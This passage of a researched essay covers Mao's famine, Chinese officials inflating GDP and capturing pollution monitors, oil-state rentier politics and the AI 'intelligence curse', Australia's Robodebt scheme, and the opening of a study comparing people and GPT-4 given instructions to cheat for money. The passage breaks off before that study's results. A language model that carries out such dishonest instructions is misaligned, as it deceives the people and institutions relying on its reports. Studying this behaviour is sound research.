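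If Dikötter is right that Mao knew all along, the need for peasants was an even weaker safeguard. Until the damage became too great or his colleagues turned against the policy, it would have failed to restrain a leader who had the facts. Mao faced strong criticism at a party conference in early 1962, and Liu largely sidelined him for a time. But that correction came from other leaders after the worst was over, and Mao later launched the Cultural Revolution partly to remove Liu.

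Peasants had little power to force a change. They could not legally leave their communes, sell grain privately or keep their own stores. They could hide grain or eat unripe crops, which helped some of them survive but also reduced the next harvest. The state needed enough villagers to work the land, but it did not need all of them. The very young and the old died at higher rates than working-age adults. This is consistent with a policy of leaving workers just enough food to farm, although children and old people are usually the most vulnerable in a famine.

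Unlike the collapsed states in Kulveit and colleagues' argument, China's government survived its failure to feed people, and the Communist Party still rules. The government's dependence on peasants probably did limit how long the policy could last, but at least 16.5 million people died before it ended.

### GDP growth as a yardstick for officials

In recent decades, Chinese officials have competed over GDP growth, a less dangerous target than grain output. An ambitious official starts by running a small district and hopes to move up to a city, a province and finally the national government. Il Post's *Quanto fidarsi, e non fidarsi, dei dati economici della Cina* (2026) lists local economic performance among the main criteria for promotion, along with party loyalty and the ability to keep order. Local governments supply much of the data behind the growth figures, so they can improve their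 reported results by changing the numbers. In 2007 Li Keqiang, then party leader of Liaoning province and later premier, admitted that the country's GDP figures were "man made".

This time, the National Bureau of Statistics in Beijing corrected for exaggeration by adjusting local GDP data downwards. As a result, the sum of local GDP figures exceeded the national figure by about 5% to 6% a year between 2003 and 2016. *A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2019) checked these adjustments against value-added tax records and other indicators that local governments were less likely to manipulate. The bureau's corrections were roughly accurate until 2008, according to NBER's *Official Statistics Overstate China's Growth Rate*. Local exaggeration then increased, and the corrections did not keep up.

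Chen and colleagues estimate that official figures overstated annual growth by 1.8 percentage points from 2010 to 2016. Over six years, an error of that size would make the economy look about a tenth larger than it was. This is substantial, but the exaggeration was far greater in 1958, when whole provinces doubled or quadrupled their harvests on paper. Outsiders could check GDP against tax records and private markets, while nobody had a similar way to check grain figures under Mao.

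Later estimates are less certain. In 2024 the economist Gao Shanwen said that growth was about 2%, not the official 5%, and then disappeared from public view for months. Il Post cautions that independent economists lack the data for a complete estimate. Gao's treatment was far milder than Peng's, but it may discourage other economists from questioning official figures.

Officials still falsify their records. *Just how far are China's local officials going in falsifying performance data?* (Wei, 2026) describes three cases that Beijing publicised in June 2026. In one, the city of Nanning invented 2.83 billion yuan of revenue, about $417 million, for 2024. It put prices on 15 plots of land that it had given to three state-owned companies for free. The companies paid the city for the land, and the city recorded the payments as revenue and then returned the money as compensation, doing this 18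 times with one plot.

### Pollution as the price of promotion, and then as a target

The pursuit of growth also increased pollution. In *Pollution for promotion*, Jia (2025) studied provincial governors from 1993 to 2010 and found that pollution rose in a province when its governor gained a connection to a powerful official in Beijing, usually because of a reshuffle there. The rise appears in both satellite data and official figures. In a 2013 working paper, Jia argues that good economic results help a governor's career more when the governor also has a patron, so a newly connected governor has a stronger reason to pursue growth, even with dirty technology. This is unusually direct evidence about optimisation pressure, because the measure stayed the same while the reward for raising it grew.

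Cities' spending followed the same incentives. *Incentives and Outcomes*, which covers 2000 to 2009, found that cities strongly favoured transport projects, which were associated with faster GDP growth and higher land prices. Environmental spending reduced pollution but had no measurable effect on officials' chances of promotion.

Beijing responded by adding environmental targets to officials' evaluations, particularly from 2005. Some of these targets worked. *Promotion Incentives and Environmental Regulation* examined 286 cities where a "one-vote veto" system tied officials' promotion to pollution targets. Industrial sulphur dioxide emissions fell significantly, but economic growth was somewhat lower as a result. The improvement was limited to the targeted pollutants.

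Water pollution shows how narrowly officials could aim at a target. In 2003 the central government installed several hundred monitoring stations on rivers and used their readings to help decide which local officials to promote. A station can detect only pollution that comes from upstream. *Watering Down Environmental Regulation in China* (He, Wang and Zhang, 2020) compared factories just upstream of the stations with those just downstream. Local officials had enforced stricter rules on the upstream factories, which made them less productive. The downstream factories continued to pollute, according to the University of Chicago's *Using Political Incentives to Fight Pollution is Costly and Inefficient*.

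Officials also interfered with the measurements. Some had workers spray water near air-quality monitors to improve the readings, according to *Strategic capture* (2025). In 2016 the central government moved the collection of air-quality data from cities to outside firms. Cities then became 16.6 percentage points more likely to award those firms other contracts, from a base of 12.5%, according to *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (2026). After a city gave its monitoring firm such a contract, reported levels of fine-particle pollution fell by 6%, while satellite measurements showed no change. The firms did not stay independent because the officials they were checking could still offer them business.

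In February 2026 the Communist Party began a national campaign to teach officials a "correct view of governance performance", aimed at vanity projects, hidden risks and heavy burdens on local communities. When the campaign was ending in August, Xi Jinping called for better "differentiated" assessment of officials, according to People's Daily's *Xi stresses consolidating, expanding campaign on correct view of governance performance* (2026). But the government has kept its national growth target, which is 4.5% to 5% for 2026. In July, People's Daily's *China's mid-year report is not only 'scorecard,' but also 'call to action'* (2026) reported first-half growth of 4.7% and described it as in line with the target.

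## States that live on oil instead of taxes

Rulers in Bengal and China let huge numbers of farmers starve even though they needed the farmers' work. People might fare even worse under a government that does not need them. States that live on oil are the closest test of this, because the government gets its money whether or not most citizens work. Kulveit and colleagues cite them for that reason.

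### Governments that need not bargain with taxpayers

In this debate, a rent is income from a scarce resource beyond the cost of producing it. If a barrel of oil costs $10 to extract and sells for $70, the rent is $60. The economist Hossein Mahdavy wrote in 1970 that governments with large rents from abroad could grow without taxing their citizens, and so became independent of them. Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani developed the idea in a book they edited in 1987. By Beblawi's definition, a rentier state gets its rent from foreigners, receives it directly and needs only a few people to produce it. A country that exports coffee does not qualify, because coffee takes many farmers to grow and they receive the money first.

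A government that needs taxes has to keep taxpayers productive and reasonably willing to pay. Suppose two governments each raise 100 units a year. One gets 90 from taxes and 10 from oil, and the other gets 10 from taxes and 90 from oil. If a tax strike cuts tax receipts by a fifth, the first government loses 18 units and the second loses 2. The theory's supporters reverse an old slogan to "no representation without taxation", meaning that a government has less reason to give people a say when it doesn't need their taxes.

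Kuwait's history fits the theory. Before oil, its rulers depended on merchants for money and had to consider their wishes. The political scientist Jill Crystal found that oil made the governments of Kuwait and Qatar less accountable to the merchants.

But oil also makes a government rich. Ross (2001) points out in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* that a ruler can spend the money on jobs and favours, on crowding out independent organisations, or on soldiers and police. A government with a sudden fortune could do all this even if it needed its citizens as much as before. Evidence about oil therefore mixes the effect of needing people less with the effect of having more money.

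### Two ways of measuring the effect of oil

Ross compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997, scoring each from 0 to 10 for democracy. He estimated how a state's score depended on its oil exports five years earlier, after allowing for its income, its previous score, the Muslim share of its population and whether it belonged to the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. Oil exports equal to about 45% of GDP, as in Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait, lowered a state's score by about 1.5 points. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of food and other farm products did not. The theory predicts this difference, because farming employs many people and brings the state little rent.

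He also made what he calls a crude test of the causes. If oil works by keeping taxes low, then controlling for taxes should shrink oil's estimated effect on democracy. Doing so shrank it by 17%, compared with 7% for government spending and 6% for military budgets. Lower dependence on taxpayers therefore explained more than either of the other two factors, but it left most of the effect unexplained, and the link between taxes and democracy disappeared when he looked two or three years ahead.

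A deeper problem with comparing countries is that they may have differed before any of them found oil. Suppose an oil state scores 2 for democracy both before and after it finds oil, while a country without oil scores 8 throughout. Comparing the two suggests that oil lowers the score by six points, but the oil state's score didn't change when it found oil, which suggests that oil had no effect and something older explains the gap. Ross reported in a footnote that oil had no statistically significant effect once he allowed for each country's permanent features.

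Haber and Menaldo (2011) centred *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* on this objection. They followed countries over time, using data going back to 1800. In their main calculation, which covers 163 countries, higher oil income went with slightly more democracy. They also individually examined 53 countries that relied on oil or other minerals. Eight showed the pattern the theory predicts, 19 showed the opposite and 26 showed no clear pattern.

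In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data and made two replies, one of which concerns the 53 countries. Suppose an oil state's score rises from 2 to 3 while a similar country without oil rises from 2 to 6. The oil state looks like a success compared with its own past, but it has fallen three points behind the other country.

Their other reply is that most of the two centuries in Haber and Menaldo's data come from before governments controlled the oil money. No country produced $100 of oil per person before 1918, and only four did in 1949. Until the 1970s, a handful of foreign companies also kept much of the profit. Governments then renegotiated their contracts or seized the companies' assets, and by one estimate governments' share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. The table shows the chance that a country became a democracy in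 any given year.

| Period | Oil income under $100 per person | $100 or more | Under $500 | $500 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940–1980 | 1.67% | 1.74% | 1.66% | 1.90% |
| 1981–2002 | 3.70% | 1.56% | 3.51% | 0.74% |

Small annual differences add up. A country with a 3.51% chance of becoming a democracy each year has about a 54% chance of becoming one within 22 years. At 0.74% a year, the chance is about 15%.

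The gap at the $100 threshold opened because countries without much oil began to democratise faster, while the rate among oil producers hardly changed. Oil seems to have helped existing autocrats survive a period in which many others fell, which is a weaker effect than turning democracies into dictatorships.

Andersen and Ross concede that they cannot prove nationalisation caused the change. Their estimates also depend on the year they assume it took effect. An extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score over five years by about 1 point out of 100 if they choose 1980, and by 4.7 points if they choose 1984.

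### When the oil runs down

If oil money protects autocrats, losing it should weaken them. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) tested this on 36 countries whose output had peaked and then fallen for at least ten years. Before the peak, their democracy scores followed the general trend among oil producers. Fifteen years after the peak, their scores were about 9 points above that trend on a 100-point scale. The rise was about 13 points in countries whose output peaked after 1980.

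Government revenue fell by about 10% of GDP in the decade after the peak. Protests for democracy became more common and elections more competitive. This is better evidence than comparing Norway with Nigeria, because each country's score changed at about the time its oil began to decline, which rulers cannot easily predict. However, a government that loses revenue has less money for police and also needs taxpayers more, and the study does not separate these two causes. The countries also remained much less democratic than those without oil.

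Specialists still disagree about how widely the effect applies. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, argue that it is largely confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Mexico and Indonesia became democracies despite their oil, and oil money arguably helped pay for decades of democracy in Venezuela. Ross's own figures partly support this view, since the estimated effect of oil fell by about 60% when he accounted for the peninsula's seven states separately.

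The institutions a country had before it found oil also matter. Bergougui and Murshed (2020) studied 100 developing countries from 1935 to 2014 and found signs of a curse only when their analysis did not account for institutions that already favoured democracy. *Oil discoveries and democracy* (Masi and Ricciuti, 2019) found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but that states that were already fairly democratic did not.

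The best-supported claim is the narrow one that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer. Ross (2015) reviewed hundreds of studies and called the evidence for it robust. *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, by Schmoll and Swenson, also reports substantial evidence for it, but no consensus that a general resource curse exists.

### Rich people without a say

A government that does not need its citizens' work might neglect them or pay them to stay quiet, and oil states have done both.

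| Country | Living conditions | Political say |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | Among the richest in the world, with an oil fund worth over $300,000 per person | A democracy before oil and ever since |
| Kuwait | High incomes, with state jobs and free services for citizens | An elected parliament, which the emir dissolved in 2024 |
| Oman | Deaths of young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010 | The sultan holds most of the power |
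| Equatorial Guinea | Deaths of young children fell only from 263 to 109 over the same period | The same president since 1979 |

Kuwaitis have lost much of their political influence but still live comfortably, which is close to relative disempowerment. In 2024 the emir suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. Most people in Equatorial Guinea have neither influence nor a decent living, which is close to absolute disempowerment.

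Oman and Equatorial Guinea were both desperately poor in the 1970s and later received similar rents, slightly over $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014. Oman's sultan built clinics and schools, while in Equatorial Guinea the president's small circle kept the money. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023) attributes this difference to the threats the rulers faced. In the 1960s and 1970s, a left-wing rebellion in the province of Dhofar threatened to bring down Oman's monarchy, and the sultan responded with social spending as well as soldiers.

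Eibl and Hertog then looked for the same pattern worldwide. In oil states where an organised movement tried to take over the central government, secondary school enrolment was 15 percentage points higher over the following 15 years than in oil states that faced no such threat. Separatist rebellions did not have this effect, probably because better schools rarely satisfy people who want their own country.

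Oman's rulers did not need taxes from most Omanis, but they depended on them not to join the rebels. That dependence seems to have done more for people's welfare than for their political rights. Taxing people again does not reliably bring rights either. Saudi Arabia introduced a sales tax in 2018 and tripled it to 15% in 2020 without holding national elections. The political scientist John Waterbury argued in 1994 that heavy taxes in the Middle East had produced revolts but not pressure for democracy.

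### Whether most people in oil states are poor

In *Position*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) propose a tax on AI use, charged per token (a small piece of text that a model processes). They warn that governments funded by AI would neglect their citizens, as they say rentier states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman do. They claim that most citizens of these states "live in abject poverty".

The claim is wrong about two of the three countries, Saudi Arabia and Oman. Output per person in 2024 was about $35,000 in Saudi Arabia and $20,000 in Oman, according to the World Bank, whose line for extreme poverty is $3 a day, or about $1,100 a year. A country where most families were destitute could hardly have cut deaths of young children to 9 in 1,000, even though averages can hide a great deal of poverty and part of this output never reaches households. The claim is also about citizens, and the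 lowest-paid people in the Gulf are mostly foreign workers.

Venezuela comes closer to a government living comfortably on oil while its people starve, but Equatorial Guinea would have been a better example. A survey by Venezuelan universities put about three quarters of the population in extreme poverty in 2021. By then, the country's oil output had already collapsed, so the government was not living comfortably on oil.

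The mistake matters because it confuses influence with welfare. Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass the token tax before they lose the incentive to look after citizens. The tax could pay for schools and benefits. But a government that lived on it would still need its citizens' work less than before, and those citizens might end up like Kuwaitis, with good services and little power over the government that provides them.

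### The intelligence curse

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) apply the rentier theory to AI that can replace human labour. They argue that governments and companies invest in people because people bring in taxes or profits, and because people can affect who holds power. Like Kulveit and colleagues, they expect the first reason to disappear if machines produce nearly all of a government's revenue.

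Parents may still want human teachers, but a government that gains nothing from educated workers has less reason to pay for schools, and parents without wages cannot pay for them either. This answers the common objection that people will always prefer humans for some jobs, such as teaching.

Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Company taxes supplied 11.5% of the average OECD country's revenue in 2022, while oil supplies about 30% of Norway's and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. If company taxes, mostly from AI, rose to similar levels, Drago and Laine would take it as a sign that the intelligence curse had begun.

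They expect AI's effect to be worse than the resource curse, because oil runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries and their people's skills, while AI keeps improving. They also doubt that the threat of revolt would protect people as it did in Oman, because AI surveillance could detect a rebellion early and autonomous drones could defeat it. They recommend strong democratic institutions and an economy that keeps human work at its centre.

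One reader of *The Intelligence Curse* doubted that AI would stop improving just when it could do every job but was not yet dangerous in itself. The same reader objected to the paper's comparison of Norway with Congo, because the two countries differ in too many ways to show what good institutions achieve. The comparison of Oman with Equatorial Guinea and the studies that follow countries over time are somewhat better evidence, but they support a weaker conclusion than Drago and Laine draw. They show that oil can prolong an autocracy, and that poverty follows in some oil states but not in others.

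### What oil states still need

Every oil state so far has needed people with weapons. The Shah of Iran spent much of his vast oil revenue on his armed forces. In late 1978, strikes by oil workers cut Iran's output from almost 6 million barrels a day to about 1.5 million. The following February, the army declared itself neutral and his government fell. Automated oil fields would have kept earning money, and an automated army might have gone on fighting, so the record of oil states probably understates how secure a ruler with AI could become.

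The same applies to officials. Gulf governments employ a large share of their citizens, partly to keep them content, but they need some of these employees to run ministries, courts and police stations. A government that replaced these officials with software could still pay their salaries, but the salaries would then be a gift that it could withdraw with little harm to itself.

Foreign workers make up roughly two thirds of Kuwait's population and do most of the work in its private companies. Kuwait needs them, but it can deport any of them and recruit others, so they have almost no political influence. For citizens, the arrangement already resembles automation, because people who cannot vote do much of the work. Full automation would end the need for these workers, who would lose their wages. It would change less for citizens, whose influence never came from the foreigners' labour, so the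 need for foreign workers biases the comparison less than the need for soldiers does.

Oil states also depend on outside economies that run on human labour. Foreigners who earn wages buy their fuel, their citizens can move abroad to work, and armies from such economies drove Iraq out of Kuwait after it invaded in 1990. In a fully automated world, no large outside economy would need people, and emigrants would have nowhere to earn a living. This is another reason to think the danger is greater than the example of oil states suggests.

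Until automation is complete, however, the comparison with oil states overstates how much influence people would lose. An oil exporter has never needed customers at home, but many AI companies sell to the public or to firms that serve the public, and they would lose business if their customers became poor. As long as that is true, ordinary people should have more economic influence over AI companies than Saudi citizens have over the sale of oil.

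Oil may also be a less worrying precedent for AI than it looks. Andersen and Ross found oil's effect on democracy only after governments had taken control of the oil money, whereas private companies own most of the leading AI systems. A government that taxed those companies lightly would still need revenue from its citizens, so the danger would come more from the companies' own power than from a government that no longer needed taxpayers.

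Finally, most of the oil states in these studies were autocracies when the money arrived, while many of the leading AI companies are in democracies. Norway has remained a democracy despite its oil wealth, which is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it seems because the state still gets about 70% of its revenue from other sources. Timor-Leste is a harder test because it is one of the world's most oil-dependent countries and did not start with strong institutions, yet it became a stable democracy. Its government could fund itself without taxing most of its citizens, but it still needed people to staff its offices, serve in its security forces and count votes.

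## A calculation in place of caseworkers: Australia's Robodebt

People have some protection when officials have to look at a case before the state acts on it. Between July 2015 and November 2019, under a scheme known as Robodebt, the Australian government dropped most of that work when recovering welfare overpayments. It spread people's annual pay from tax records evenly over time and, with no legal basis, used the result to claim debts from about 433,000 people.

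The fullest account of Robodebt comes from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes. barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reprints the inquiry's overview, which describes the scheme and the checks it replaced.

### How officials handled a mismatch before 2015

Australian benefits depend on a person's earnings each fortnight, so someone who loses work gets help at once. Claimants declare those earnings to Centrelink, the agency that pays benefits. Employers report each worker's annual pay to the tax office. The Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink, had compared the two sets of records for years.

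Each year it picked out about 20,000 files with large gaps and a strong likelihood of overpayment. A compliance officer read each file and contacted the claimant, who could often explain the gap. If the claimant could not, the officer required the employer to say more precisely what it had paid. The officer could raise a debt only after these checks. Officers averaged a person's income only in limited circumstances, and often with the person's agreement that the average was accurate.

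Under Robodebt, the department treated the tax figure as correct unless the claimant disproved it. It sent a letter asking the person to explain the gap online. If the person did not reply, could not produce evidence or agreed with the tax figure, the system averaged the pay, calculated a debt and could add a 10% penalty. The demands went back about five years, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months.

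Kathryn Campbell, the department's secretary (its most senior official), described the plan to senators in 2015. According to a hearing record from the Parliament of Australia, she said the department would tell 800,000 customers that it had two sources for their income and ask them to "Tell us which is correct." Both sources were correct for many people.

### Half a year's wages spread over a whole year

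Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December, or A$26,000 over 13 fortnights. She then loses her job and claims benefit from January to June, truthfully declaring that she earns nothing. Her employer reports A$26,000 for the financial year, which runs from July to June, without saying when she worked. The system divides the total by 26 and treats her as earning A$1,000 every fortnight.

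To work out what she would owe, suppose a simplified benefit pays A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$200.

| | What happened | What averaging assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Pay in each fortnight of work | A$2,000 | A$1,000 |
| Pay in each fortnight on benefit | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due each fortnight from January to June | A$500 | A$100 |
| Overpayment across 13 fortnights | A$0 | A$5,200 |

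With the penalty, the bill is A$5,720. If she logs on and correctly confirms that she earned A$26,000, she gets the same bill. If her employer had reported the dates she worked, the average would have been A$2,000 a fortnight for July to December, and she would have owed nothing. The method produces the same bill for someone who did earn A$1,000 every fortnight and hid it, and for that person the bill is correct.

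Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the Royal Commission, explains in Austaxpolicy that averaging was especially unreliable for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide, and for people without standard full-time hours. Both groups are also likely to need benefits for part of a year.

### The savings target and the missing legal warning

The government elected in 2013 had promised to control the budget. In January 2015 its new social services minister, Scott Morrison, said he planned to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". That May the government announced welfare measures that it expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years. Most of the savings were to come from 866,857 income mismatches in the three financial years from 2010 to 2013.

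Officials predicted gross savings of A$1.1 billion from those cases, or about A$1,270 per case. They assumed that the uninvestigated mismatches contained large debts. But compliance officers had already checked the 20,000 or so most suspicious files for each year, and the Royal Commission thought those files had probably yielded most of the money.

The Department of Social Services was responsible for welfare policy, and its own lawyers had told it in late 2014 that they doubted averaging was consistent with the law, which based benefits on actual fortnightly income. InQueensland's *Robodebt bureaucrats ‘not troubled’ by accuracy doubts raised over welfare debts* (2022) reports that separate policy advice predicted averaged debts would not survive a legal challenge and noted "an element of a reversal of proof".

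In February 2015 Morrison signed a briefing which advised that the plan would need a change in the law, and he asked officials to develop the proposal. Within two weeks, a draft for Cabinet stated that no new law was needed. The draft did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the method of assessing income would stay the same. A Cabinet committee approved the plan on 25 March. To make averaging lawful, parliament would have had to rewrite people's past entitlements, which would certainly have met opposition.

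The Royal Commission found that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled. He rejects its criticisms as wrong and unsubstantiated, according to RealKM's *Robodebt royal commission findings revealed, individuals referred for criminal prosecution*.

### What people chose and what the software changed

Robodebt "was not technically an AI system", as the lawyer Raymond Sun says in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. Its central rule was a division anybody could do on paper. People decided to treat the answer as proof of a debt and to add a penalty. They also left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that claimants would have to use the website. Holmes observed during the hearings that the department could still have asked employers for details when claimants did not reply.

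The software also sometimes deleted earnings that people had already declared, or counted the same job twice because the employer's name was written in two different ways. Officials launched it before testing the screens on users or properly evaluating the pilot.

More importantly, it removed the compliance officer from the process. An officer reading the file of the woman in the example would have seen that she claimed benefit for only six months, and could have asked her employer for dates. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes the Royal Commission's finding that the online system issued debts based on incorrect data "with no review".

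The online system also allowed the department to approach far more people. After the full launch in September 2016, the department sent 20,000 letters a week, about as many as the files its officers used to review in a year. The 2015 pilots had shown that only about 40% of people made contact. Many letters went to old addresses or to online accounts that former claimants no longer checked. By late January 2017, the department had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

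Some people first heard of their debt from a debt collector. The department could also take money from current benefits and tax refunds. Mothers of people who had died by suicide after receiving debt notices gave evidence to the Royal Commission, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

Officers had used income averaging before Robodebt, but they had not applied it by default to anyone who failed to reply. Defenders of the scheme said that averaging was not new. The Canberra Times' *Income averaging a longstanding practice inquiry told* reports that Andrew Asten, chief of staff to the minister Alan Tudge, told the inquiry the practice had been "used for a long time by governments of both colours".

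### Staff who objected

Several officials saw the problems and spoke up, but the proposal went ahead. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) reports that in 2014 Tenille Collins, an assistant director in the compliance branch, objected that the department was putting the policy forward without testing it.

Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in Queensland, emailed Campbell in February 2017 that Centrelink was in effect "stealing" from its customers. Campbell told the inquiry that she had not read all of Taylor's documents and had passed them to the relevant part of the department, as The Northern Daily Leader reports, but she did not send them to the lawyers. A few weeks before Taylor's email, staff had been told in a message that the department had not changed how it assessed income or calculated debts. The Royal Commission found that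 Campbell knew this was false. Taylor retired in mid-2017, according to The Canberra Times. Other staff told the inquiry that they had felt silenced or had left the public service.

Karen Harfield, the general manager for customer compliance, realised by about September 2016 that the department was averaging more people's income than it had intended. The New Daily's *Top staff ‘resistant’ to Robodebt overhaul* (2022) reports her evidence that senior colleagues resisted an overhaul because the budget targets required more reviews.

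These objections had less effect than the refusals at Leipzig, where commanders needed men to carry out their orders. A compliance officer who refused to work on Robodebt could not stop the letters, because the software sent them.

### Why correction took four years

Some claimants appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which set aside a number of debts because an average could not prove what someone had earned in a particular fortnight. The department recalculated those debts and kept averaging everyone else's income. It did not appeal the decisions, although an appeal might have produced a ruling that applied more widely, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at this level. Individual appeals suit mistakes that officials make one at a time, but Robodebt repeated one mistake across hundreds of thousands of cases, and victims had to discover it on their own, from a debt notice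 that did not explain the calculation.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, opened an inquiry in January 2017. An in-house lawyer at the Department of Social Services then wrote new advice that averaging was acceptable as a last resort, citing no statute or case. When the Ombudsman asked for earlier advice, senior officials handed over the 2014 warning and said the plan had changed since then, which was untrue. The Ombudsman reported in April that the system followed the law, and ministers cited that report against their critics for the next two years. In August 2018 an outside law firm sent the department draft advice that averaging was not permissible, but nobody asked the firm to complete it.

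Two people challenged their debts in the Federal Court in 2019. In the first case, *Masterton*, the department avoided a ruling by recalculating the debt to zero, but its lawyers suggested consulting the Solicitor-General, the government's senior barrister. He advised in September that an average could not establish a debt without evidence that the person's pay was steady. The government conceded the second case, *Amato*, in November and stopped raising debts from averages alone.

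A class action began the same month. In 2020 the government agreed to refund A$746 million to about 381,000 people and to cancel others' unpaid debts. In 2021 Justice Bernard Murphy approved a further settlement of A$112 million. The New Daily's *‘Shameful chapter’* (2021) reports that he was not convinced the government had known from the start that the scheme was unlawful, and that he thought a "stuff-up" more likely than a conspiracy.

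The Royal Commission then published documents that the claimants' lawyers had never seen, and the claimants sought to reopen the case. In June 2026 another Federal Court judge, Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, replaced the old settlement with one that adds as much as A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in compensation. The new settlement covers a further claim that officials knew the scheme was unlawful or recklessly ignored the possibility. No court has tried that claim, but Beach thought it was especially strong for the period after the start of 2017. Some relatives and partners of people whose deaths Robodebt contributed to can also claim. The last payments are due in 2028.

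Penalties for individuals have been light. An official taskforce found that 12 current and former public servants had broken their code of conduct 97 times, according to SBS's *Human services officials breached code of conduct over robodebt, taskforce finds*. Campbell was responsible for 12 of the breaches, which included creating a culture that kept staff from properly raising problems.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) examined six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it. It found that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, Mark Withnell by intentionally misleading officials who were preparing the Cabinet proposal in 2015, and Serena Wilson by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared the other four, including Campbell and Morrison, of corrupt conduct. It referred no one for prosecution, because key admissions to its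 investigators are inadmissible in a criminal trial.

The government had little financial reason to please Robodebt's victims, since they cost it money, so implicit alignment did little for them. Unlike the peasants of Bengal, however, they could sue the government, and a court could bind it. Automation may even have helped them in court. Because the department had applied one rule to everybody, a single ruling could discredit all the averaged debts. Thousands of separate misjudgements by caseworkers would have been harder to find and reverse.

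### Whether caseworkers would have done the same

For about a year before the online launch, the department ran a manual version in which staff handled the cases but could raise a debt from tax data if the claimant did not respond. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Part A* counts this as the first stage of Robodebt. Parliament of Australia's *Centrelink's compliance program* gives the results for each financial year.

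| Year | Completed reviews | Share that raised a debt | Department's costs (A$ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–16, manual | 101,563 | 98% | 72 |
| 2016–17, online launch | 214,842 | 74% | 110 |
| 2017–18 | 220,401 | 75% | 193 |
| 2018–19 | 418,835 | 84% | 231 |

Staff in the manual year completed about five times as many reviews as officers had before 2015, and 98% of them ended in a debt. The department may have started with its most suspicious files, so this rate does not show that people were harsher than the software. But it is good evidence that a human in the process protects claimants very little when instructed to accept the tax figure. Officers had protected claimants under the older system because they had the time and authority to find out what someone had earned.

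The online launch doubled the number of reviews, but not all the later growth came from software. The website worked so badly that the department had to bring in many temporary staff. The cost of a review fell from about A$707 in the manual year to A$514 in the next, then rose to A$875.

The programme's reported savings were also a poor measure of what people owed. By June 2019 the department had recorded "fiscal savings" of A$1.94 billion, but only A$714 million in cash, at a cost of A$606 million. The refunds and the two settlements could come to about A$1.4 billion, roughly twice the cash the department had reported.

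Caseworkers using the pre-2015 checks could not have met the original target. At 20,000 files a year, 866,857 cases would have taken them 43 years. The government would have had to hire many more officers, which would have used up much of the expected savings, or tell the existing ones to stop checking. It told them to stop checking in 2015, before the software was ready. But the target still depended on automation, because officials had assumed when calculating the savings that most cases would need no staff. Without that prospect, Cabinet would have seen a much smaller saving and had less reason to approve the scheme.

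## People and language models given the same instruction to make money

Unlike the software behind Robodebt, which could not object to sending a debt notice, a language model can decline an instruction or warn somebody about it, so researchers can test whether people and models refuse the same instructions. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) compares what people and models do when someone tells them to cheat for money. The researchers ran 13 experiments with more than 8,000 participants, according to a press release of the same title from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development.

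### Cheating through a machine

Several of the experiments used a die-roll task, which psychologists have long relied on to measure dishonesty. Participants watched ten rolls of a die on a screen and reported each result. They earned one cent for reporting a one, two cents for a two, and so on. A participant who reported every roll accurately earned 35 cents in total, while one who reported ten sixes earned 60 cents.

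Some participants reported the rolls themselves. Others had to instruct a simple computer program to report for them, in one of three ways.

| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Themselves | 95% |
| By writing a rule for each possible roll | about 75% |
| By choosing example data to train the program | about 50% |
| By setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

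Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to people's discomfort at seeing themselves as dishonest. Someone who writes rules for the program has to spell out the lie, for example by telling it to report a six whenever the die shows a one, whereas someone who turns a dial towards profit only sets a goal and leaves the program to work out how to reach it.

The figure for the dial probably overstates deliberate cheating. The dial had seven settings, and anyone who chose less than full accuracy counted as dishonest, including people who may have thought a middle setting was harmless. But more than a quarter of the participants turned it all the way to profit, compared with 5% who cheated at all when they reported for themselves. In a second experiment, about half the participants chose to use the program, and they cheated at much the same rates.

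These results concern the person giving the instruction, and a vague aim can have the same effect when the recipient is human. A manager who gives staff a sales target, for example, also sets a goal and leaves the method to someone else. Köbis and colleagues asked 390 people to write instructions in ordinary English, one for a human agent and one for a language model. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and participants did not ask for significantly more cheating from models than from people.

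### Who carries out a dishonest instruction

The researchers then gave the written instructions to 975 people and to GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. Both reported honestly for almost all of the honest instructions. Their reports differed when the writer wanted the maximum amount of cheating.

The researchers repeated the comparison with a tax game. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers and then had to declare their income, knowing that 35% of the amount they declared would go to the Red Cross. The table shows how often each kind of agent complied completely when instructed to be fully dishonest.

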